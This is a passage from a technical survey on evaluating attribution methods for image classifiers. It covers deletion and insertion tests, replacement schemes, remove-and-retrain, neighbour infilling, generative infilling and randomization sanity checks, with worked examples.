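This requires changes varied enough for the matrix to have an inverse. Yeh and colleagues show that several familiar methods are the best answer for particular changes, once the slopes are multiplied by the size of the change where needed:

| Changes that the test makes | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
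|---|---|
| All features to one fixed reference | any that satisfies completeness |
| A tiny change to one feature at a time | the gradient |
| One feature at a time to zero | occlusion, the drop in output from removing each feature alone |
| Random sets of features to zero, with a particular weighting | Shapley values |

The choice of input changes therefore nearly determines which method scores best. This is useful if the changes represent something the user cares about, such as the loss of a sensor, but it makes infidelity a poor way to compare methods meant to answer different questions.

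### Eleven replacements on ImageNet

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, examined how much replacement values matter for deep networks. They first computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and the classifier ResNet50. They then compared deletion and insertion rankings on 14,000 explanations under eleven replacement schemes:

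- constant colours: zero, a random colour, the dataset's mean or median colour, or the mean colour of the photograph itself;
- noise: values from a uniform or a normal distribution;
- shuffling: moving the pixels around within a small area or across the whole image;
- scrambling: permuting the magnitudes or the phases of the image's Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of waves.

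The deletion rankings changed a great deal with the replacement scheme, so a researcher could pick a scheme that favours a particular method. The insertion rankings were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading. They measured how far each altered image was from the training data by comparing the network's internal features for that image with those for the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it. The exact share depends on the cutoff between near and far.

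Their explanation is that insertion begins with an image unlike anything in training, so the methods that score best are those that bring the network back to familiar inputs in the fewest steps. The same methods would then do well under every replacement. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment does not rule out that these methods are better at finding sufficient features. The stability also depends on the network. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the insertion rankings varied more across nine schemes, and the deletion rankings were as unreliable as before.

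The replacements also don't remove all the evidence for a class. When Picard and colleagues gave a ResNet50 images made up only of replacement values, it confidently predicted a class for most of the replacement schemes. The last steps of a deletion test and the first steps of an insertion test may therefore reflect the network's response to noise or a flat colour.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared attribution-based removal with random removal and concluded that the output falls during a deletion test both because information is lost and because isolated missing pixels look unfamiliar. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) found that integrated gradients produced by far the steepest initial fall, after which its curve levelled off. The review connects this with adversarial examples, in which small changes to an input fool a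 network, and notes that occlusion and LRP did not encounter this problem. A steep early fall can thus come from pixels where the network is easy to fool.

### Two propositions about linear models

Picard and colleagues also prove that the conflict between replacements arises in linear models. Their first proposition says that with zero as the replacement value, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all achieve the lowest possible deletion score. The feature removed k-th stays in the input for k − 1 of the d recorded steps, so it adds (k − 1) · wᵢxᵢ to the sum of the outputs. The sum is smallest when the largest products wᵢxᵢ go first, and all four methods rank features by this product. (The paper's formula for integrated gradients has an extra factor of 1/2, a slip that doesn't affect the ranking.)

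The second proposition concerns a test that adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of replacing it. According to the proposition, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which rank features by their weights, achieve the lowest deletion score in this test.

As stated, the second proposition is wrong. The noise averages 1/2, so adding it to feature i raises the expected output by wᵢ/2. To keep the outputs low, the test should disturb the features with the smallest weights first. With weights (1, 3) and input (5, 1), the expected outputs are:

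- x₁ first: 8, 8.5, 10;
- x₂ first: 8, 9.5, 10.

The gradient ranks x₂ first, which gives the worse result. The error in the proof is in its last step, which treats the order that maximises a sum as the one that minimises it. The paper's extension to insertion fails for the same reason. Both claims become true if the test subtracts the noise, which gives 8, 7.5, 6 for x₁ first and 8, 6.5, 6 for x₂ first. If the noise averages zero, every order has the same expected score.

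The error doesn't undermine the paper's general point, since the example with (0, 0) and (4, −1) shows that the winner can change even in a linear model. It doesn't affect the experiments either, because their uniform-noise scheme replaces pixels with noise rather than adding noise to them. In a linear model, this replacement has the same average effect as setting each feature to 1/2, so the winner is integrated gradients with a reference of 1/2 for every feature.

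### Removing information without leaving the training data

Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove the information in a feature while keeping the altered image close to the training data. They measured how much information was removed by how far the logits shrink as the replacement covers more of the image. No existing scheme did both well. Those that removed more information also moved the images further from the training data.

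In their view, filling the gap with realistic content from a generative model, an imputation method, doesn't solve the problem. They give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the test removes the snow, the generative model puts it back because the rest of the image shows a husky in a winter scene. They conclude that a replacement should depend on the network, not on the image being explained, because a grey patch that looks empty to people may contain evidence for the network.

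Their own replacement is an image that produces zeros in the network's penultimate layer, so that only the constant terms of the last layer determine the logits. They find it by solving

φ* = arg min ‖f_ℓ(ℱ⁻¹(r · e^{iφ}))‖²,

where f_ℓ is the network up to the penultimate layer and ℱ⁻¹ turns a list of waves back into an image. The search fixes the strengths r of the waves at their average over the dataset, which keeps the result looking more natural, and adjusts only their phases φ. The resulting images differ greatly from one network to another.

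This replacement offered a better trade-off between the two aims than the existing schemes, partly because of its design. An image with zeros in the penultimate layer necessarily has small logits, and Picard and colleagues note that zero activations would also limit its measured distance from the training data. They acknowledge that the search may fail to find the best image. A better trade-off also does not show that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is more accurate. By the linear argument, a test with this replacement would give an advantage to integrated gradients with the same image as its reference.

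### Combining the two removal orders

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) had already tried to resolve the conflicting rankings. They found that the order of six attribution methods changed with the replacement used for removed features, and proposed a combined measure called symmetric relevance gain (SRG). SRG is the area under the curve when the least important features are removed first, minus the area when the most important are removed first. The first curve is the insertion curve in reverse, so SRG amounts to the insertion score minus the deletion score, like the DiffID measure used to compare paths. SRG made the rankings more consistent in their tests.

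Picard and colleagues tested SRG with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacement schemes and found its rankings as unstable as those of deletion and insertion. They attribute the difference from Blücher and colleagues' results to the choice of replacements. The earlier study used only schemes that, by Picard and colleagues' measurements, remove relatively little information and stay close to the training data.

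The linear example supports Picard and colleagues' result. When the replacement values are zeros, the insertion sum minus the deletion sum is 2 for ranking x₁ first and −2 for ranking x₂ first. With (4, −1), the differences are −5 and 5. The better-scoring ranking switches on both halves of SRG because the two sets of replacement values define different comparisons. Unfamiliar images play no part in this reversal.

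### Rankings that change from image to image

Published scores are usually averages over hundreds or thousands of images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) asked whether such an average helps predict the score on another image. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and compared four attribution methods with an edge detector that does not use the network. Their removal tests covered all 10,000 test images and replaced up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels.

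To measure consistency, they treated each image as a judge that ranks the methods and computed Krippendorff's α,

α = 1 − D_o/D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for removing the most important pixels first and replacing them with the dataset's mean colour. Without the edge detector, which most images agreed was poor on this test, the value was 0.37. With random colours as replacements, it fell to 0.13.

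The averages were very precise because there were so many images, but they depended on the details of the test. Gradient times input ranked first with mean-colour replacement, and SHAP ranked first with random colours. Removing the least important pixels first reversed the order, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, doing best and gradient times input coming last.

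Tomsett and colleagues trace the reversal to two causes. First, edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of even colour, and setting those areas to the mean colour removes little that the network needs. Second, for methods with negative scores, the test removed the most negative pixels first. This should raise the output, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, leaving little room for an increase. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 80%, these methods did better than random removal.

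An edge detector's success on the least-important-first test is a serious warning about the test, because the detector does not use the network and so its map cannot be faithful to it. However, Tomsett and colleagues studied only one small network and one dataset, and they present the study as an example of what can go wrong rather than a general conclusion. They advise researchers to run the same reliability checks on their own data and models.

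### Attributions fitted to the test

One can search directly for attributions with a low deletion area or low infidelity. Yeh and colleagues did this for infidelity, using a test that removes square patches from images. They computed the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity on that test and compared it with existing methods. On handwritten digits, its infidelity was 0.46, compared with 1.20 for SHAP, 1.88 for integrated gradients and 2.38 for the gradient. They point out that this is expected, since only their attribution was optimised for that test.

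They sought outside confirmation in a study with 16 people. Each image had a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and the network relied on only one of the two. People identified the half in use 88% of the time from an attribution fitted to the removal of either half, compared with 53% from integrated gradients and 47% from the gradient. The result supports fitting an attribution to a test when the test matches the user's question, and here both concerned the two halves. The study was small and doesn't show that the same attribution would help with other questions.

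Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, apply the idea to insertion and deletion curves. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce attributions for a fixed classifier:

1. The second network reads the classifier's internal activations for an image and gives every pixel a score.
2. The procedure draws a random number k, keeps the k highest-scoring pixels and replaces the rest.
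3. It rewards the second network according to the probability that the classifier still gives to its original class.

The reward averaged over k is the area under the insertion curve. Ranking changes in discrete steps and has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation to the cut-off between kept and replaced pixels. It also adds random noise to the scores so that different sets of pixels are kept.

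Møller and colleagues state that optimising insertion also optimises deletion, because the two areas add up to 1 when the replacements are the same. This follows from their formula for the deletion curve, which removes the least important features first and so reproduces the insertion curve in reverse. The claim does not hold for the usual deletion test. In the three-feature example above, the best insertion order starts with x₁ and the best deletion order starts with x₃.

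They evaluated Ra-NEM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by the insertion area minus the deletion area, with blurring as the replacement for insertion and zeros for deletion:

| Network | Ra-NEM | Best other method | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) | 0.332 |
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) | 0.397 |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (integrated gradients) | 0.456 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) | 0.313 |

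NEMt, an earlier method, also trains a second network. Ra-NEM came first on three of the four classifiers, although its leads over RISE on ResNet50 and over integrated gradients on ViT were less statistically significant than its other leads. It came fifth on VGG16. Møller and colleagues suggest that this is because Ra-NEM predicts an attribution in one pass, whereas most competing methods probe the classifier's output for each new image.

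The training procedure used zeros, blurring and noise as replacements, including both of those used in the evaluation. Møller and colleagues defend their results by showing that Ra-NEM also ranked first on ConvNeXt when they used any one of the three replacements for both curves. That comparison included only two other methods, and Ra-NEM had trained with all three replacements. Better evidence comes from a version trained only with noise, which scored 0.465 on ConvNeXt, compared with 0.468 for the full version. The evaluation used no noise, so what this version learned carried over to replacements it had not seen in training.

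Ra-NEM had still trained on the same kind of task as the test. It also scored better on another of the paper's measures, the share of the image that must be removed before the predicted class changes (0.168 on ResNet50, against 0.242 for RISE), but this too involves removing pixels in order of their scores and replacing them with zeros. Ra-NEM also did well on the paper's stability and randomization tests, which differ more from its training. But Møller and colleagues acknowledge that a method that uses the classifier's activations will almost inevitably change its attributions when the classifier's weights are randomized.

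Ra-NEM's scores only rank the features, so a score twice as high doesn't mean twice the effect, and infidelity cannot sensibly be applied to them. Even the ranking is a compromise, because the best pair of features need not contain the best single feature. For f = max(x₁, 2x₂x₃) at (1, 1, 1), with 0 as the replacement value, x₁ is the best single feature but x₂ and x₃ are the best pair, so no ranking is right for both sizes.

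Training an attribution method to find the pixels that preserve a prediction when the rest are blacked out is reasonable if the user wants to know which pixels those are, and a high score means the training succeeded. The score is much weaker evidence that the attribution describes how the classifier processed the original photograph. Training may find sets of pixels that preserve the prediction only because the classifier behaves oddly on partly blacked-out images, and these sets would score highly on a test that uses similar images.

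Evaluators can also choose test settings that favor a method they already prefer. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) treats this as an attack on the evaluation and shows that seemingly harmless changes to the settings can greatly alter the results for several attribution methods, networks and datasets. It proposes ranking methods across many settings instead of one. This makes it harder to favor a method by picking a single setting, although the evaluator still decides which settings to include.

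## Retraining the model or filling in removed features

The output can fall during a deletion test because the altered images are unfamiliar to the network, as well as because information was lost. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth therefore held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, but the original network had never learned to work from so few pixels.

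Inputs with removed features can differ from those the network was trained on. Researchers have tried to fix this either by training the network on such altered inputs or by filling in the removed features with more natural values.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues' test is called ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
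2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, highest scores first, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A larger fall in accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). They removed the top-ranked pixels, using five shares of the image, and also ran a version that kept those pixels and removed the rest. This gave 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all.

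On Food 101, where the accuracy on unaltered photographs was 84.54%, the results included these:

| Ranking of pixels | Accuracy, 50% removed | Accuracy, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.80 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 78.91 | 69.58 |
| Plain gradient | 83.09 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.78 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 77.25 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.97 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 64.83 | 8.34 |
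| VarGrad | 67.40 | 15.69 |

Removing the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest did less damage than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad did no better. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random removal. The pattern was similar on the other datasets, although guided backpropagation narrowly beat random removal on Food 101 and Birdsnap with only 10% of the pixels removed.

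The basic methods did poorly partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed scores, which left pixels with strongly negative scores in the image. When they squared the scores first, the basic methods did slightly better than random but still much worse than SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. They could not explain the remaining gap.

### What the data contain and what the model uses

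*GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR evaluates a series of newly trained networks, so its results indicate whether a method finds the features that matter in the dataset more than whether it finds those that matter to one particular model. These two sets of features can differ when several features carry the same information.

Suppose again that the model is f = x₁ and that x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and are 0 or 1 equally often. The label is x₁, and a third feature, x₃, is an unrelated coin flip. A faithful attribution gives all the credit to x₁. But if ROAR removes x₁, the retrained network predicts the label from x₂ with 100% accuracy, as though x₁ had not mattered. The faithful attribution scores both x₂ and x₃ as 0, so ROAR may well remove x₃ next, which leaves accuracy at 100%. An attribution that splits the credit equally between x₁ and x₂ leads ROAR to remove both, and accuracy falls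 to 50%. This attribution therefore does better under ROAR, although f ignores x₂.

Shapley values with conditional removal split the credit in this way. ROAR can therefore score an attribution that is true to the data higher than one that is true to the model. A deletion test on the original model would correctly show that x₂ is unimportant to f, because replacing x₂ does not change f.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may stay high until the last copy of some information is removed. They recommend testing several levels of removal, since a sudden late drop in accuracy would reveal the redundancy, though not which copy the model used.

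A model can also rely on a feature that is unrelated to the label. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that an attribution can improve its ROAR result while losing all information about the model. The proof uses two unrelated features, the first of which is the label. If a badly trained model uses only the second feature, a faithful attribution ranks that feature highest, but removing it does not reduce the accuracy of a newly trained network. An attribution that ranks the first feature highest for every model gets a better ROAR result, because removing that feature reduces accuracy to chance. This is a serious weakness of ROAR, since people often compute attributions to find out whether a model relies on the wrong feature.

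The same problem affects the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR. Only 4 of the 16 features were related to the label, but all 16 contained a strong shared noise signal. When they removed the 12 unrelated features first, the accuracy of a fixed linear model fell quickly, whereas the accuracy of a retrained model held until all 12 were gone. They counted this as a success for ROAR because the ranking was the worst possible. However, a least-squares model generally gives weight to the 12 features, because they let it subtract the shared noise from the other four. The fixed model's falling accuracy therefore correctly showed that it depended on the 12 features, while the flat ROAR curve correctly showed that a retrained model could predict the label without them.

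### Classes that show in the shape of the gap

Retraining also lets the new network use information that the original never had. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted early on that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues analysed the consequences in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), using the example of a classifier that reports whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution highlights the object, so ROAR removes it and leaves a blank patch in its place. The new network can tell from the patch which side the object was on, so its accuracy doesn't fall and ROAR wrongly rates the attribution as poor.

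They describe the effect with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the mask (the record of which pixels the test removed) and x̃ the altered image. Then

I(x̃; C) = I(C; x̃ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x̃).

The left side limits the accuracy that a new network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third is the information the mask would add to the altered image. It is zero if the mask can be recovered from that image, which is nearly always possible when the replacement is a constant colour. In the left-or-right example with two equally likely classes, the three terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits, so the new network can identify the class from the mask alone.

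Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks from CIFAR-10 pictures to see how much real masks reveal. With masks from integrated gradients averaged by SmoothGrad, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

### Filling pixels from their neighbours

Rong and colleagues address this by making the gaps hard to detect. Their test, ROAD (Remove and Debias), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little random noise. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the average is 4 · 0.6/6 + 4 · 0.3/12 = 0.5. Where missing pixels touch, their values depend on one another, so the method solves a system of linear equations for all of them. Without the noise, a network could recognise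 filled pixels because they would be exact averages of their neighbours.

They compared eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 under different versions of the test, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated:

| Versions compared | Constant colour | Filled from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
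| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Leakage can explain why the two removal orders disagreed so much when a constant colour replaced the removed pixels. A mask that reveals the class keeps accuracy high in both orders. This counts against an attribution when the most important pixels are removed first, and in its favour when the least important are removed first. With a constant colour, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients ranked last among the method's variants in one order and first in the other. When the removed pixels were filled in instead, it ranked first in both.

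Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it hardly changed the rankings once the removed pixels were filled in, and this cut the time to evaluate integrated gradients from 3,903 seconds to 33. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR with eight methods, five levels of removal and three repetitions, and could not report results for ImageNet because ROAR required too many retrainings.

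The higher agreement is good evidence that leakage had distorted the earlier results, but tests that agree can still share a fault. Full agreement between removal orders is also not a sensible goal, because one method may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels, as Rong and colleagues note.

### Smoother maps score better

Both ROAR and ROAD can reward a heat map simply for being smooth. In the 2026 version of their paper, Song and colleagues blurred finished heat maps and ran both tests again. Blurring uses neither the network nor the image, so it cannot add information about the model. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78, although some of the improvements were small. The comparisons covered three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal.

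This does not prove that the blurred maps were worse explanations. Averaging several noisy measurements adds no information either, but it can bring the result closer to the truth. A comparison of two random removals provides stronger evidence. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy when half of each image was removed as scattered random pixels, but only 28% when half was removed as a single random rectangle. Neither choice depends on the model, so the difference in accuracy came from the shape of the removed area.

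Nearby pixels carry similar information, as x₁ and x₂ do in the example above. A retrained network can infer an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, and ROAD fills it in from them directly, but neither can recover a large block. This probably explains some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues saw removing whole objects while the weaker methods removed scattered pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports the same effect in its own method, which matched Grad-CAM on ROAR only after smoothing. Song and colleagues advise researchers to report each map's smoothness alongside its score.

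### Training once with random gaps

Another way to prevent leakage is to choose at random which features to remove during training. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model once, on inputs with up to a share β of their features removed at random, and uses that copy to test every attribution method. The test removes a random subset of the top-ranked features, amounting to at most a share β of the whole input. For an image of 1,000 pixels with β = 0.1, the limit is 100 pixels, so a test that would have removed 250 of the top 500 pixels removes 100 instead.

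To check the test itself, they made six versions of an attribution by replacing increasing amounts of it with noise, and assumed that the correct order was from least to most noisy. The table gives the rank correlation between this order and the test's order when the most important pixels are removed first, with signs set so that 1 means the orders match and −1 means they are reversed. R-Fidelity is an earlier test that also removes a random part of the top features, but without fine-tuning.

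| Test | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM versions almost exactly backwards on CIFAR-100. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to leakage and possibly to training problems. A preference for smooth maps would have pushed the ranking the other way, so ROAR must have at least one other distortion. In the table, fine-tuning made a difference in only one of the four cases. In the other three, removing a random part of the top features was enough.

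Noise is easy to detect, so success here doesn't show that F-Fidelity can rank two noise-free attributions that disagree. The scores also describe the fine-tuned copy instead of the original model. In the example with f = x₁, randomly removing features during fine-tuning would train the copy to use x₂ whenever x₁ is missing, so the faithful attribution could again score poorly.

The mismatch disappears if people use the fine-tuned network itself. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this with the language model RoBERTa, and reports that training with masked tokens did not reduce performance on any of 16 datasets. For images, *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) also aligns training and test inputs. It chooses masks independently of the image and its class, so I(C; M) is exactly zero.

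### Generating a replacement

Image generators can fill gaps far more convincingly than an average of neighbouring pixels. Picard and colleagues objected that a generator may put back the very evidence that the test removed. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, partly avoid this by telling the generator to draw something else:

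1. Find the classifier's second choice for the photograph.
2. Erase the highest-scoring patches, from 10% to 50% of the image.
3. Have Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, fill them, with the name of the second-choice class as its prompt.
4. Count a success only if the classifier now predicts that class.

A change to an unrelated class, which often indicates an out-of-distribution image, does not count as a success. For each success, the attribution method is applied to the new prediction. The success is then weighted by the share of top pixels in this new attribution that lie in the redrawn area or already supported the second choice in the original photograph.

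Cohen and colleagues judged the infilling test by how far it separated real attributions from random ones, on a scale where the best and worst methods are 1 apart. On ResNet-50 the average distance was 0.49 with infilling, 0.43 with blurring and 0.26 with plain deletion. On VGG the figures were 0.55, 0.42 and 0.18. On a vision transformer, blurring did about as well as infilling. The older tests ranked SmoothGrad first on the convolutional networks, while infilling favoured Grad-CAM or a related method, FullGrad. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad had scored well because removing the scattered pixels it highlights produced unfamiliar images.

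However, infilling has its own bias towards coarse methods such as Grad-CAM, because it works on patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It uses patches because the generator handles scattered single pixels badly. The weight also depends on a second attribution from the method under test, so a method can score better when its two attributions agree. In a study with 22 people, participants overwhelmingly preferred the heat maps that infilling ranked first to those that the older tests ranked first. Cohen and colleagues take this as support for both plausibility and faithfulness, but human preference is evidence only of plausibility.

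The test is slow and covers only classes that the generator can draw recognisably, which for ResNet-50 are 661 of ImageNet's 1,000. Plain replacement remains in use. *Learn to Rank* (2026) compares attribution methods by deletion and insertion, averaging the results over black, mean-colour and blurred replacements.

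## Tests with a known answer: randomized models and planted features

Deletion tests, with or without retraining, lack an independent record of what the model uses. Researchers can instead build cases where they know part of the right answer before they compute any attribution. In a randomization test, they destroy what a network has learned and check whether its attributions change. In a planted-feature test, they design the training data so that the network learns to rely on a chosen feature, then check whether the attribution highlights it.

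### Random weights and shuffled labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two randomization tests. The first replaces a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, from the layer nearest the output to the layer nearest the pixels. After each step, the tester recomputes the attribution for the same image and compares it with the original. A variant randomizes a single layer and keeps the trained weights everywhere else.

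In the second test, the tester shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it reproduces more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These labels are unrelated to the images, so the network has to memorise them and does no better than chance on new images. The tester then compares this network's attributions with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with random diagnoses produced the same heat maps as one trained with the real diagnoses, the heat maps would explain nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

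Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity with metrics that included Spearman's rank correlation, computed on both the signed scores and their absolute values, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch. They ran the tests on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomized in 17 stages, and on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

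The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the backward pass, hardly changed however many layers had random weights. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation scores by those of Grad-CAM. When the labels were random, guided backpropagation changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure. A bird remained recognisable in their heat maps after several stages of randomization, and the rank correlation of absolute scores stayed high, but the correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost at once.

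### Why a heat map can outlast the weights

Gradient times input has the image itself as a factor, which explains the split result. Take an image of eight pixels, four black (0) and four white (1), and two networks with unrelated slopes:

| | Each black pixel | White 1 | White 2 | White 3 | White 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, first network | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Scores, second network | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 |

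The rank correlation between the two lists is 0. With absolute values it is 0.78, because both lists put the black pixels last, and a heat map of absolute scores would show the same white shape for both networks. Integrated gradients with a black reference behaves the same way. Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that integrated gradients passes the test if the signs are kept, and the signed correlations that Adebayo and colleagues reported support this. Heat maps of absolute scores can still mislead readers who judge them by eye.

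A network's architecture can also make edges appear in a heat map. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that slides one small filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. In a one-dimensional example, the filter is (1, 1, −1) and a row of pixels has the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, continuing at the same brightness on both sides. Where the brightness is even, every ReLU is on and each pixel's slope is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. At the step, one position gives 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so its ReLU is off, and the slopes along the row are 1, 1, 0, 0, 2, 1, 1. The heat map marks the edge even though the filter is arbitrary and untrained.

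In deep networks, the plain gradient tends to look like noise, while guided backpropagation keeps more of the input image. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, who found that under certain conditions guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input even when the weights are random. Of the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested, guided backpropagation and its variants gave the maps most similar to an edge detector's.

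If the ReLU rule is responsible, guided backpropagation should behave differently in a network without ReLUs. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested such a network, the object detector EfficientDet-D0. Without ReLUs, guided backpropagation is the same as the plain gradient, and its heat map turned into noise when the weights were random. With another detector, Faster R-CNN, it produced a checkerboard pattern whose regularity kept the SSIM high.

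They also scored the changes by eye on six criteria. All four attribution methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on a third detector, SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of guided backpropagation scored 1 and the two versions of integrated gradients scored 5. The scores therefore depended more on the network than on the attribution method, although 15 images scored by eye are weak evidence for a general rule.

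### Noise passes the test

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) begins with two tests that give conflicting rankings. In the first, the researchers blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using three networks. The class probability fell much faster with guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP than with the plain gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. The second, the randomization test, ranks guided backpropagation below those three. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that removal tests also have faults, so the conflict alone does not show which test is wrong.

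They trace part of it to the similarity measure. For patches A and B at the same place in two heat maps, the SSIM is

(2μ_A·μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance between the patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the patches are unrelated, σ_AB is zero and the second factor is close to zero. The test counts low similarity as success, so a method that never consults the network and returns fresh random numbers each time gets an almost perfect result.

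Noise also improves the test result of a method that does use the image. Suppose that a heat map is the sum of a fixed picture with variance 1 and fresh noise with variance 3, and that randomizing the weights changes only the noise. The covariance is then 1 and each variance is 4, so the second factor is about 2/(4 + 4) = 0.25, compared with 1 without the noise. The method responds to the network no more than before, but the lower similarity gives it a far better result. Noise lowers rank correlation in the same way. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so this effect favours the methods that did well in the original study.

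### What stays in place when the top is random

The order of randomization causes another problem. When only the upper layers are randomized, the network is still a composition g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g the random upper part. If φ does not respond to a pixel, the network cannot respond to it either, whatever g is, so a faithful attribution has to score that pixel zero before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues show this on VGG-16 with everything above the 12th layer randomized. The surface of a lake and a lawn had low scores both times, and the outline of a fish stood out both times.

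Strong activations also tend to stay influential when weights are randomized. Consider a unit that receives input through random weights from two equally large groups of units, one with activations at least ten times those of the other. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group has about a 3% chance of matching or exceeding it. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, this is the probability that a standard Cauchy variable is 10 or more. Randomizing the weights changes the output, but the parts of the image that strongly activate the lower layers will usually still matter most.

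ResNets preserve even more, because their skip connections carry a layer's input past it unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class logits remained strongly correlated with their old values, and the LRP heat map hardly changed. A faithful attribution should change little when the logits change little, but it would get a lower score on the randomization test for doing so.

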